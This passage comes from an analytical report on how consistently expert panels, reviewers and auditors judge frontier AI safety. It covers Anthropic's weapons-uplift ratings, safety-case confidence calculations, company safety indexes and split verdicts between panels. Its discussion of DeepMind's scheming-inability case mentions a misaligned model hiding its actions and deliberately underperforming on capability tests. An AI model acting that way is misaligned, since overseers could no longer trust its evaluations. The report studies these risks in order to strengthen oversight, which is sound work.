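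The threshold was also open to interpretation. At the time, a model crossed CB-2 if it could "significantly help" certain groups to develop weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making people more productive. It instead asked whether access to the model was comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and later rewrote the threshold to require that a model could substitute for scarce experts. Two panels that gave identical ratings could therefore have reached opposite verdicts if they had read the original threshold differently.

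### Mythos 5 and the case of the indistinguishable teams

In June 2026, Anthropic said its decision that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold was "much less clear and obvious" than earlier decisions. Chemistry experts rated the model at or near the level of a specialist, and occasionally close to the level of a world-leading expert. Two biology experts considered it at least as good as a knowledgeable specialist.

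A separate panel from the consulting firm Deloitte also tested Mythos 5, which is the closest these tests come to having a second panel. Anthropic reports that the panel's conclusions were consistent with those of the other experts, but it describes the agreement only in words. Two panels can agree that a model is good at reviewing literature and poor at correcting its mistakes, yet disagree about whether it should score a 3 or a 4.

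The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might cross CB-2 came from an exercise with a harmless goal. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to develop a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three specialised in plant diseases and three were general microbiologists. Independent experts rated two of the three generalist teams above all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

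With so few teams, the ranking is weak evidence. If all six teams were equally good and their order was random, the top two would both be generalists 20% of the time. Because all the teams used the model, the exercise also did not measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher overall, although the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from specialists. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, its partner in the exercise, concluded that the model let the generalists make up for most of their missing expertise.

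The graders may also have been poor at recognising expert work. If their scores were mostly noise, they could not have told the teams apart even if the specialists' plans were much better. Low reliability would then make a model look more dangerous, because finding no difference between the groups is taken as a sign of danger. In RAND's study, noise would make a model look safer, because finding no difference was reassuring. An organiser could test the graders by including submissions of known quality, such as a good plan to which another expert has added serious mistakes.

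### How much can three chemists tell us?

The three chemistry experts' ratings of Mythos 5.1 amount to roughly 3, 3 and 0, so the median is 3 and the average is 2. Replacing one of the more favourable experts with someone who agreed with the third would lower the median to 0. In a panel of three, replacing one person can move the median almost the full length of the scale, even though a median usually gives some protection against an unusual rating.

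Comparisons between models can be more dependable when the same experts rate both, because differences in the experts' strictness largely cancel out. According to Anthropic, biology experts who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model as equal or worse. Differences in strictness still matter when a panel judges a model against a fixed threshold.

Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross CB-2, but objected that the decision relied too heavily on the subjective judgments of a small number of experts, perhaps fewer than ten by their estimate. They asked Anthropic to recruit more experts and develop new automated tests. They also wanted outside assessors to examine the unpublished evidence, since Anthropic had not reported any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities.

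More chemists would make the result depend less on any one of them, but would not fix another weakness in the ratings. The experts generally tested an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards, so that it would not refuse to answer. Anthropic suspects that this version had worse judgment than the final model, which could have made Mythos 5.1 look less capable than it was. This modestly reduced the company's confidence in the results, but it still considered them relevant because it saw similar weaknesses in the final version.

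Anthropic chose its experts and interpreted their ratings, so a second panel that it also selected might overlook the same things as the first. An independent panel with access to the same evidence would better show how much the verdict depends on who organises the test.

### Who should grade a plan?

Experts who develop a scenario with a model may not be the best judges of whether it would work. The experts who tested Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated their own scenarios as largely feasible, but every plan by the non-expert teams that used Mythos 5 had at least one critical gap. When members of Anthropic's science fellowship attempted a similar task with Mythos 5.1, their plans were rated only marginally feasible.

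The simplest explanation is that the experts knew more and made better plans. But people may also be generous when they judge their own work, and in earlier red-teaming research, attackers judged their own success differently than other reviewers did. Anthropic could separate these explanations by asking experts to grade each other's scenarios without knowing who wrote them.

Independent graders gave low feasibility scores in the exercise for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. According to the system card (the technical document that accompanies a model), quoted by Mowshowitz, no report from any model tested so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a judgment about what the model can do applies to both.

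Most participants, however, considered Mythos 5.2 essential. Of the 16 who worked on one scenario, 13 said that completing it within 16 hours would have been impossible without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same about the other. These answers are consistent with the low scores, because people can depend on a model to write a plan that still would not work. Since reliance on the model and the quality of the plan are separate measures, a developer needs to decide beforehand how much weight to give each.

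Graders also estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for those made with another recent model, Opus 5.5. For the crop exercise with Mythos 5, the average estimate was 72.5 days, ranging from 40 to 95. The tasks were different, so the lower estimate for Mythos 5.2 doesn't necessarily mean it is less useful than Mythos 5. The wide range for Mythos 5 also suggests that such estimates are more useful for detecting large time savings than for comparing similar models.

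Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have crossed CB-2. Anthropic had partly provided this kind of information in April with its rule for Mythos Preview, which required a 4 from a third of the experts. The rule was debatable, but it let outsiders see how far the result was from the threshold. Anthropic's account of the expert ratings for Mythos 5.1 has no such rule. It explains why the company found the model's weaknesses disqualifying, but readers cannot work out how different the ratings would have had to be to change the decision.

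A mistake about one model can also affect decisions about later ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 places that model below CB-2 partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its disqualifying weaknesses. Using earlier evidence this way is reasonable, but if the experts had underestimated Mythos 5.1, the same error would make Opus 5.5 look safer than it is, and the two decisions would not independently confirm each other.

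### Asking staff whether a model can replace them

Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates progress, for example by doubling its pace. Automated tests used to help show that a model had not crossed the threshold, but Mythos Preview exceeded the best human results on all of them, so Anthropic had to rely more on the judgment of people who used the model at work.

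In a survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought there was a 50% chance it could do so after three months of improvements to the software around it. Even if the 18 had been a random sample of staff, the share of all staff who held the first view could be anywhere from below 1% to 27%, and the share who held the second could be anywhere from 6% to 48%.

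The survey measured the threshold only indirectly. Replacing an entry-level employee is much easier than replacing the entire research staff, so a "yes" would not have meant that the model had reached the threshold. The near-unanimous "no" is more informative, because a model that cannot replace an entry-level researcher cannot replace all the senior ones either. It is weaker evidence about acceleration, since a model could speed up research a great deal without replacing anyone.

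Anthropic suspected that fewer participants would answer "yes" if it discussed the question with them, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not hold such a discussion this time. Clarifying a question can remove real misunderstandings. But if an organiser questions only the people who gave alarming answers, the number of those answers can fall but not rise. To avoid this bias, the organiser would also have to ask some of those who said "no" what they had in mind.

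Anthropic based its decision mainly on its experience of using the model, not simply on a count of the answers. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its safety policy, made the qualitative judgment that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing its researchers. The officer drew on conversations with employees and observations of their work. Anthropic acknowledged that it is difficult to explain the basis for this judgment clearly to outsiders. Because one person combined many people's experiences, we don't know whether another officer with the same information would have reached the same conclusion.

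For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again relied mainly on its staff's experience, but added a test called CoBench. The model sees the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer by comparing it with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic believes that a model capable of replacing its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. The comparison with known answers makes the scores easier to check than a survey, although people still had to choose the 85% threshold.

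METR (2026), an outside evaluator, also assessed this capability in an early version of Mythos 5.2. It considered the model a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers but thought, with some uncertainty, that it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR based its view of the improvement mainly on a programming task, a questionnaire Anthropic had answered and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. If Anthropic's staff were mistaken about the model, some of their mistakes could have influenced METR. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, though METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text.

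Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. He cited a later METR assessment, which estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. In its decision on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had looked for a sustained doubling caused by AI. The 1.9 estimate is just below that threshold, but the true figure could be far above it, so reasonable experts could reach different verdicts from the same estimate.

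### Who publishes agreement figures?

Anthropic's accounts of the expert ratings for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 do not include a kappa, an alpha or an intraclass correlation. The Mythos 5.1 account gives the most information about disagreement, with a chart that plots each expert's rating and a mention of the chemist who gave a 0. OpenAI has shown that a developer can release agreement figures by publishing percentages for the clinicians who judged its models' answers about mental health. However, those percentages measure agreement about the quality of answers, not about dangerous capabilities.

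Anthropic already has the data to calculate how closely some graders agreed. Several outside experts independently graded the ten participants' plans for Mythos Preview, and the same graders scored all five teams in the crop exercise for Mythos 5.1. Measuring agreement on the uplift ratings would take more work, because each expert rated their own sessions with the model. A second expert would have to read the records of those sessions and rate them without seeing the first expert's score.

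With only five or ten plans, any coefficient would be imprecise, but the individual scores would still be useful. For example, Anthropic reports that the graders did not judge any of the Mythos Preview plans to be both highly dependent on the model and likely to succeed. This verdict would be more convincing if every grader had scored every plan far below the threshold than if some graders had considered a plan dangerous and been outvoted.

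## How consistently can reviewers judge safety cases and company safety practices?

A test result, such as a score for a weapon plan, is usually only one piece of evidence in a safety case. A reviewer of the whole case also has to judge how well the evidence supports each claim and whether the claims together show that the system is acceptably safe.

### Where judgment enters a safety case

The cyber safety case that Barrett and colleagues examined includes a claim about emergencies. It holds that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its AI offline. Three narrower claims support this:

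- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer revises the safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
- The developer takes the AI offline within one day of the safety case ceasing to hold.

These periods add up to seven days only if each step begins as soon as the previous one ends. Barrett and colleagues state this assumption separately, as a "side-claim", so that reviewers can question it. Other side-claims connect the evidence to the claims. For example, the evidence for the last step is a successful test of an emergency procedure, which supports the claim only if the test resembled a real emergency. A reviewer might doubt that it did, because staff may not follow the procedure under pressure. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater.

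Two reviewers who read the same documents can disagree about how realistic the test was, whether there would be delays between the steps, and which defeaters (reasons to doubt the claim) are serious enough to justify rejecting it.

### Seven judgments that all have to hold

To estimate their confidence in this part of the case, a reviewer needs seven probabilities. Each of the three narrower claims requires two, one for the claim given its evidence and one for its side-claim, and the seventh is for the assumption that there are no delays. If all seven conditions must hold and they are independent, the reviewer's overall confidence is the product of the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues got about 20% using illustrative values, such as 60% for the monitoring evidence.

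They then calculated how confident a reviewer would have to be in each component to reach 95% confidence overall. If all seven probabilities are equal, each must be about 0.993 (p⁷ = 0.95).

| Confidence in each of the seven components | Confidence in the whole |
|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% |
| 98% | 87% |
| 95% | 70% |
| 90% | 48% |

Barrett and colleagues also tried using language models to estimate such probabilities. They expect a probability of 99.3% to be extremely difficult to justify for claims about frontier AI, and this is only a small part of a safety case. With 50 such parts, each would need a probability of 99.9%.

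Small differences between reviewers matter a great deal here. Few people could explain why they are 99% confident in a claim rather than 98%, but across seven components that difference lowers confidence in the whole case from 93% to 87%. A reviewer who is consistently one percentage point more doubtful than a colleague about each component ends up almost seven points more doubtful about the whole. Random errors of one point on each component partly cancel and typically add up to about 2.6 points (the square root of 7). Consistent differences between reviewers, or level noise, are therefore more harmful than random errors of the same size.

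Multiplication also penalises thoroughness, because every uncertain claim added lowers the total. A developer who states an assumption therefore gets a lower total than one who relies on it without stating it. Reviewers can adjust the total upwards, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these adjustments are subjective.

### When several arguments support the same claim

The requirement is less strict if different arguments address the same doubts in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give an example in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and reviewing safety cases, and Barrett and colleagues also used it. The example is a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Suppose testing makes a reviewer 95% confident in the claim, and analyzing the code without running it makes the reviewer 90% confident.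 If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

The reviewer also has to judge whether the methods are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by the reviewer's confidence that they are, which gives 89.5% when that confidence is 90%. This seems too low, because testing alone gave 95%, and more supporting evidence should not make a claim less believable. Their own formula for arguments that overlap completely would give 95%.

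The formula for combining a reviewer's confidence in separate claims can matter more than the probabilities themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with three supporting claims, in which the reviewer has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the three claims relate to the main claim | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nothing is known about how their doubts overlap | At least 55% |
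| All are necessary, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each covers a separate and equally important part of the risk | 85% |
| They all address the same doubts, so only the strongest counts | 90% |
| They address the same doubts in independent ways | 99.7% |

Two reviewers could agree on all three numbers, yet one could still report 61% and the other 99.7%. An organiser who wants to compare reviewers should therefore ask how they think the claims fit together, as well as how confident they are.

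Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend simple multiplication for general use because it ignores these differences, but they consider it correct for the seven-day example, where each step depends on the success of the one before. Very high confidence is therefore still needed when every step has to work, even with better formulas.

In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both great skill at hiding its actions and a basic awareness of its situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacks at least one of these. If a reviewer is 90% confident that Gemini lacks the first and 90% confident that it lacks the second, and the two judgments are independent, the reviewer can be 99% confident that it lacks at least one. That confidence should be lower if the two judgments tend to be wrong together.

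But the evidence for both comes from tests of the model's behaviour, and a model could deliberately perform badly on all of them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, criticise DeepMind for not ruling this out. If this possibility accounts for half of the 10% doubt about each ability, confidence that Gemini lacks at least one can be at most 95%.

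### Can reviewers trust the numbers?

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve ways of calculating confidence. For nine of them, they found examples that gave implausible results. They could not construct fair counterexamples for the other three, two of which had no worked example to test.

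In one of their examples, a system is safe if the developer has dealt with every hazard on a list. Reducing confidence that the list is complete from 85% to 0.01% should invalidate the argument, but the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Methods that average confidence across claims have another problem. Two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten claims with 95% each raises the average to 90.9%, even though the weak claim is no stronger.

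Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers using Assurance 2.0 calculate probabilities only after judging the argument logically sound. A claim with 0.01% confidence would already have failed that check. They consider the example with ten claims contrived, because ten small pieces of evidence would each justify less confidence than the whole. A reviewer could also give the ten claims the same total weight as the original claim, which would keep the average at 72.5%. But reviewers may disagree on the weights, and a developer has an incentive to divide the argument favourably.

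The reply deals with the most extreme counterexamples, but it moves some of the disagreement to an earlier stage, when reviewers decide whether each claim is well enough supported to count as true. They will all reject a claim with 0.01% confidence, but might disagree about one with 80%. A reviewer who rejects that claim never calculates a probability, while one who accepts it may report a high one.

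Graydon and Holloway also asked for evidence from controlled experiments or historical studies that these methods lead to trustworthy decisions. Showing that a formula avoids known counterexamples does not meet that request. Many practitioners have similar doubts. Barrett and colleagues describe interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

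### What happens when several people assess the same argument?

Only one of the twelve techniques came with an experiment. Graydon and Holloway report that its inventors, Cyra and Górski, divided 31 master's students into three groups and asked them to judge how strongly given premises supported a conclusion. The students answered some questions twice, and a student's two answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points on a five-point scale, depending on the type of argument.

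This measures occasion noise, which is how much one person's judgments of the same material vary from one time to another, not agreement between reviewers. Two different students would probably have differed more. Experienced reviewers may be more consistent than students, but real safety cases are far longer and more complicated than the isolated steps in the experiment.

The review of DeepMind's safety case is more realistic. Six people each worked on it for about a day a week for three months. They first read the case separately, wrote down their doubts, and could already see that it was incomplete. How many problems each reviewer noticed immediately depended on their experience with AI, testing and safety engineering. Together, the six found many of the problems in this first reading that they later analysed in detail, so a group can produce a fuller list than most of its members would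 alone.

The reviewers considered the necessary probabilities too subjective to report, so they had less need to agree on numbers. Instead, they described the evidence using five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's tests of stealth, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth to cause harm in real use. These are largely the judgments of the two team members who did this part of the work.

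Another team could have reached a different verdict by making other choices at the start:

- **Purpose.** The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or intended it as research. They judged it by the stricter standards for a release.
- **Severe harm.** DeepMind had not set a threshold for this, so the reviewers chose one: losses of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
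- **Attitude.** They deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counteract the developer's tendency to look for evidence that it was safe.

The reviewers cite two accidents to show that an ordinary mistake can cause severe harm without any stealth, but only one meets their own definition of severe harm. The faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 cost over $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone, which is above their threshold. The trading firm Knight Capital's 2012 software error cost about $460 million, which is below it. Reviewers with a lower threshold could use both examples.

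Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0 and took part in this review, so the review is not an independent test of the method. Giving the same safety case to two teams would be a better test, but a review took four months of work in total, and AI developers often want to release models quickly. In less thorough reviews, reviewers might agree for the wrong reasons. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of how to automate such reviews, warns that reviewers can focus on how a case is presented because its arguments and evidence are hard to trace. They might then all approve a well-written case that has a serious flaw.

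### What the AI Safety Index can and can't show

Ratings of whole companies depend on similar judgments. For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gives its seven reviewers the evidence on each indicator and a description of the absolute standard for each grade. The institute assigns reviewers to domains based on their expertise. They give each company one grade per domain and can add a written explanation. The institute publishes the reviewers' names and average grades, but not their individual grades.

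Without the individual grades, outsiders can't calculate an ICC or Krippendorff's alpha, and can't tell which differences between companies are larger than the noise. In the summer 2026 edition, Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, each company would have had 42 grades, and raising one of them by a single step (for example, from D to D+) would have added about 0.007 to its overall score. Two such changes would have put Alibaba ahead of Z.ai, and about three would have raised OpenAI's 2.28 to a C+. Since some reviewers skipped some domains, each grade counted for more, and fewer changes might have been enough.

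The institute also reports that existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling extremely capable AI, is the industry's weakest domain. That may well be true, as six of the nine companies received an F in it. But different reviewers graded different domains, so stricter reviewers could explain part of the gap. Checking this would require comparing the grades that the same reviewers gave in several domains.

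The institute could publish much of this information without revealing who gave which grade. For each domain, it could state how many reviewers there were, how much their grades typically differed, and how the ranking would change if any one reviewer's grades were left out.

Discretion lets reviewers account for a serious weakness that makes the rest of a company's safety framework much less useful. For example, a fixed list of points might give too much credit to a detailed framework that the company's leaders can override whenever they like. Fixed weights would also require the institute to decide how important each precaution is, and it convened the panel partly because outsiders find this hard to judge.

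AI researchers and governance experts may grade companies more honestly if their grades are confidential. They may later want data, funding or jobs from those companies, and may be reluctant to give a low grade in public. They also have less reason to please their colleagues if their grades are confidential. However, outsiders will find it harder to notice a reviewer whose grades are careless or consistently extreme.

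### More detailed scoring

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety frameworks, divides the task into much smaller judgments. Its method, which Stelling and colleagues describe in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, has 65 criteria in four groups: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. The Future of Life Institute uses the same four headings for its safety frameworks domain and draws on SaferAI's evidence, but its own reviewers assign the grades. Comparing the two sets of results would therefore be a useful check, because any difference in the rankings would more likely come from the judging than from the evidence.

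The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers first published in October 2023, uses 100 yes-or-no indicators of whether a company discloses particular information. Two researchers scored ten companies separately and agreed on about 85% of the 1,000 decisions before discussing the rest. The average company met 37 indicators, so random scoring at that rate would have produced about 53% agreement. Correcting for that chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.68, roughly twice the kappa for accepting or rejecting papers at NeurIPS.

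Questions about transparency are easier to answer, though. Whether a company has published the results of a safety test is mostly a matter of fact, but a reviewer for the AI Safety Index also has to judge whether the test was any good. A company could score well on transparency by publishing full details of poor precautions, so detailed scoring can improve reliability while measuring something other than safety.

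### Scope, weight and measurement

Financial ratings show what can happen when several organisations try to measure the same broad quality. Rating agencies score companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, and investors use the scores to choose shares. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies and found that the correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. They divided the disagreement into three parts:

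| Source of disagreement | Share of the disagreement among ESG agencies | What it would mean for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | Two raters examine the same whistleblowing policy, and one considers it much better than the other does |
| Scope | 38% | One rater includes military work and another does not |
| Weight | 6% | Both include whistleblowing, but one gives it more importance |

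If AI safety ratings resembled ESG ratings, having all raters use the same weights would remove little of the disagreement. To reduce it further, raters would have to agree on what good performance looks like for each indicator. But ESG agencies collect their own data and choose their own indicators, while all reviewers for the AI Safety Index receive the same evidence on the same 37 indicators. This should reduce differences in scope and measurement, so the weights may cause a larger share of the remaining disagreement.

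Reviewers grade whole domains, so publishing their grades would not settle this question. If one reviewer gives a company a B for governance and another gives it a D, they may disagree about the quality of its whistleblowing policy or about how much that policy matters. To tell which, the institute would have to ask at least some reviewers to score each indicator and state how much weight they gave it.

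Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company seemed to affect how it scored that company in specific categories. The same could happen with AI companies. Anthropic leads five of the Index's six domains, which may mean that it takes more precautions than its competitors. But reviewers who consider it the most responsible company might also interpret unclear evidence in its favour. An organiser could test this by hiding the companies' names in some of the evidence, although experts would probably recognise many of the companies.

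### Almost twice as fast, or about twice as fast?

A company and an outside reviewer can also disagree about what the same evidence means. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was significantly accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

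METR had access to a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

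"Less than 2" and "roughly 2" both accurately describe 1.97, but they give readers different impressions of whether Anthropic had reached a threshold of 2. As with METR's estimate of 1.9, the evidence could not show whether the company was above or below the threshold. A rule set in advance could have treated, for example, a 30% chance of being above the threshold as a warning.

Reviewers still had to use judgment when they had more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which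 implies that they were not unanimous.

Other experts can't easily check METR's interpretation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers advance faster. This is a reasonable concern, but a second group of reviewers could examine the evidence confidentially.

Reviews can also differ because reviewers receive different information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. If two reviews with such different access reached different verdicts on the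 same question, readers could not tell whether the reviewers had judged the evidence differently or had seen different evidence.

### What the new audit rules require

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will take place every year from 2028.

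Developers can choose to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. This does not apply in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or when the developer has searched for a suitable evaluator and not found one. The Code sets requirements for evaluators' expertise and information security and asks for tests that others can reproduce, but it does not set a minimum level of agreement between evaluators.

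Test results are easier to reproduce than judgments. Two evaluators can run the same test, get the same score and disagree about whether it shows that the model is safe. Annual audits by a single auditor have a similar limitation. If a new auditor reaches a less favourable verdict than last year's auditor did, the company may have become less careful or the new auditor may be stricter. Regulators could find out how much the choice of auditor matters by occasionally having two auditors assess the same evidence separately.

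Auditors will probably agree more on whether a developer carried out every test that its safety framework promised, which they can largely check against records, than on whether those tests were adequate. Assessing adequacy requires the same kinds of judgment as reviewing a safety case, including what counts as severe harm and how much doubt is acceptable.

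## What do these levels of disagreement mean for a pass-or-fail safety decision?

The best figures on how often two panels reach opposite verdicts come from NeurIPS and research funders, so we need to know how far they apply to AI safety.

### Does the record of peer review carry over?

Safety panels, like peer review panels, are small. Three chemists rated Mythos 5.1, and three reviewers normally score an NIH application. Both kinds of panel also apply broad criteria, since "acceptable risk" is about as open to interpretation as "significant research". A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but neither kind of panel gets such quick feedback, so panelists have few chances to discover that they are too strict or too lenient.

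The finding that about half of accepted papers would change if the review were repeated does not carry over to safety panels, because it depends on competition for places. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of its papers, so its cut-off falls wherever the places run out, often among many papers of similar quality. A safety panel judges each system against a fixed threshold, so it could pass all of them or none. Some of its decisions are also clear, such as the one on Mythos Preview for the higher weapons threshold.

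Safety reviewers can also order another test when they are unsure, whereas a funder can rarely try out a project before paying for it. Safety reviewers may have more time too, as did the team that spent three months on DeepMind's safety case.

Clear cases may become rarer, though. Developers usually test each new model as capabilities increase, so one will eventually be close to the pass-or-fail threshold. Anthropic already found its decision on Mythos 5 harder than its earlier ones.

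Some features of safety panels could make them less trustworthy than peer review. A developer often chooses and pays the experts, and may prefer people whose judgment it already trusts. It also controls much of the evidence, so if it leaves out an important test, every expert misses the same thing. Many AI safety researchers have similar training and worry about similar attacks, so they are more likely to all overlook an unfamiliar one.

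The European Union has tried to avoid the first of these problems in the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from any job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence, and requires them to publish their interests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel has 60 members, who began two-year terms in 2026.

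The panel's access to evidence is more limited. To get information from a developer, the member leading a task needs the support of at least a third of the panel. The EU's AI Office can still refuse, for example if it foresees a risk to confidentiality. If it agrees, only the members working on that task can see the information.

The way experts are selected, the gaps in their evidence and the assumptions they share all lead them to make the same mistakes, which increases agreement. A safety panel could therefore agree more closely than NeurIPS reviewers do and still be wrong more often.

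### How often would two panels split?

Suppose panels' scores follow a bell curve, two panels are equally strict on average, and half of all systems pass. If each panel's average score has reliability r, the two panels will reach different verdicts on this share of systems:

share of split verdicts = arccos(r) / π

Arccos(r) is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is r. Perfectly reliable panels (r = 1) never split, and panels whose scores are pure noise (r = 0) split half the time. If the pass line is stricter or more lenient, the share of splits has to be calculated numerically.

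| Reliability of each panel | Split verdicts if half of systems fail | Split verdicts if 10% fail | Systems failed by one panel that the other would pass, if 10% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 32% | 13% | 66% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 9% | 44% |
| 0.90 | 14% | 6% | 31% |

Three psychiatrists rated mental health answers, and their average score had a reliability of 0.53. If the pass mark were set at the median score, two panels like this one would disagree on whether an answer passes in almost a third of cases. Two panels of 11 psychiatrists, enough for a reliability of about 0.80, would still disagree in a fifth of cases.

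A British trial in which grant applicants reviewed each other's proposals found a similar benefit from larger panels. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports that reliability rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, close to the 0.67 that the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. If the pass mark were set at the median score, this increase would reduce the chance that two panels of the same size reach opposite verdicts from 37% to 25%.

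When only 10% of systems fail, the panels disagree less often because most systems pass by a wide margin. But a second panel is then much less likely to confirm a "fail". With a reliability of 0.53, it would pass two-thirds of the systems that the first panel failed. Reporting only that the two panels agreed on 87% of systems would hide this.

These figures are averages over many systems. For a single system, the panel is more likely to make the right decision the further the system's true score is from the pass-or-fail line, relative to the panel's typical error. The true score is the average that all possible experts would give. In the earlier invented example, three experts scored answers from 0 to 10, and their average had a typical error of about 1.1 points.

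| Distance of the true score from the line | Chance that one panel gets the verdict wrong | Chance that two panels split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 33% | 44% |
| 1 point | 19% | 30% |
| 2 points | 4% | 7% |
| 3 points | 0.4% | 0.7% |

If nine out of ten systems were 3 points from the pass-fail line and the tenth was half a point from it, two panels would reach different verdicts on only 5% of systems, and most of those would be the close ones. A panel can therefore be dependable for most systems but little better than chance for those nearest the line.

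Without convening a second panel, an organiser can roughly estimate how often one would reach a different decision. *Pass-Fail Reliability for Tests With Cut Scores* (1994) describes how to divide one test into two halves, each with its own pass mark, to estimate whether a student who passed would pass again. Similarly, an organiser could randomly divide six experts into two groups of three and count how often the groups' averages fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. Two full panels of six would disagree less often than these halves, but the comparison would not reveal any mistake that all six experts share.

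### Majority or veto?

Panels that vote need a rule for turning votes into a verdict. Suppose each of three experts has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe system and a 20% chance of failing a safe one, and their errors are independent.

With a majority rule, the panel is wrong if at least two experts are wrong. The chance of this is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%, for both safe and unsafe systems. If any expert can veto a system, the panel misses an unsafe one only when all three experts are wrong, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But it passes a safe system only when all three are right, so it wrongly fails 49% of safe systems (1 − 0.8³).

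The veto's low miss rate depends heavily on the experts making their errors independently. Suppose each expert is still wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases all three make the same mistake, perhaps because the developer left out a test. In the remaining cases, they err independently.

| Experts' errors | Majority: unsafe systems missed | Majority: safe systems failed | Veto: unsafe systems missed | Veto: safe systems failed |
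|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 10% | 0.8% | 49% |
| About half shared | 13% | 13% | 10% | 37% |
| Entirely shared | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

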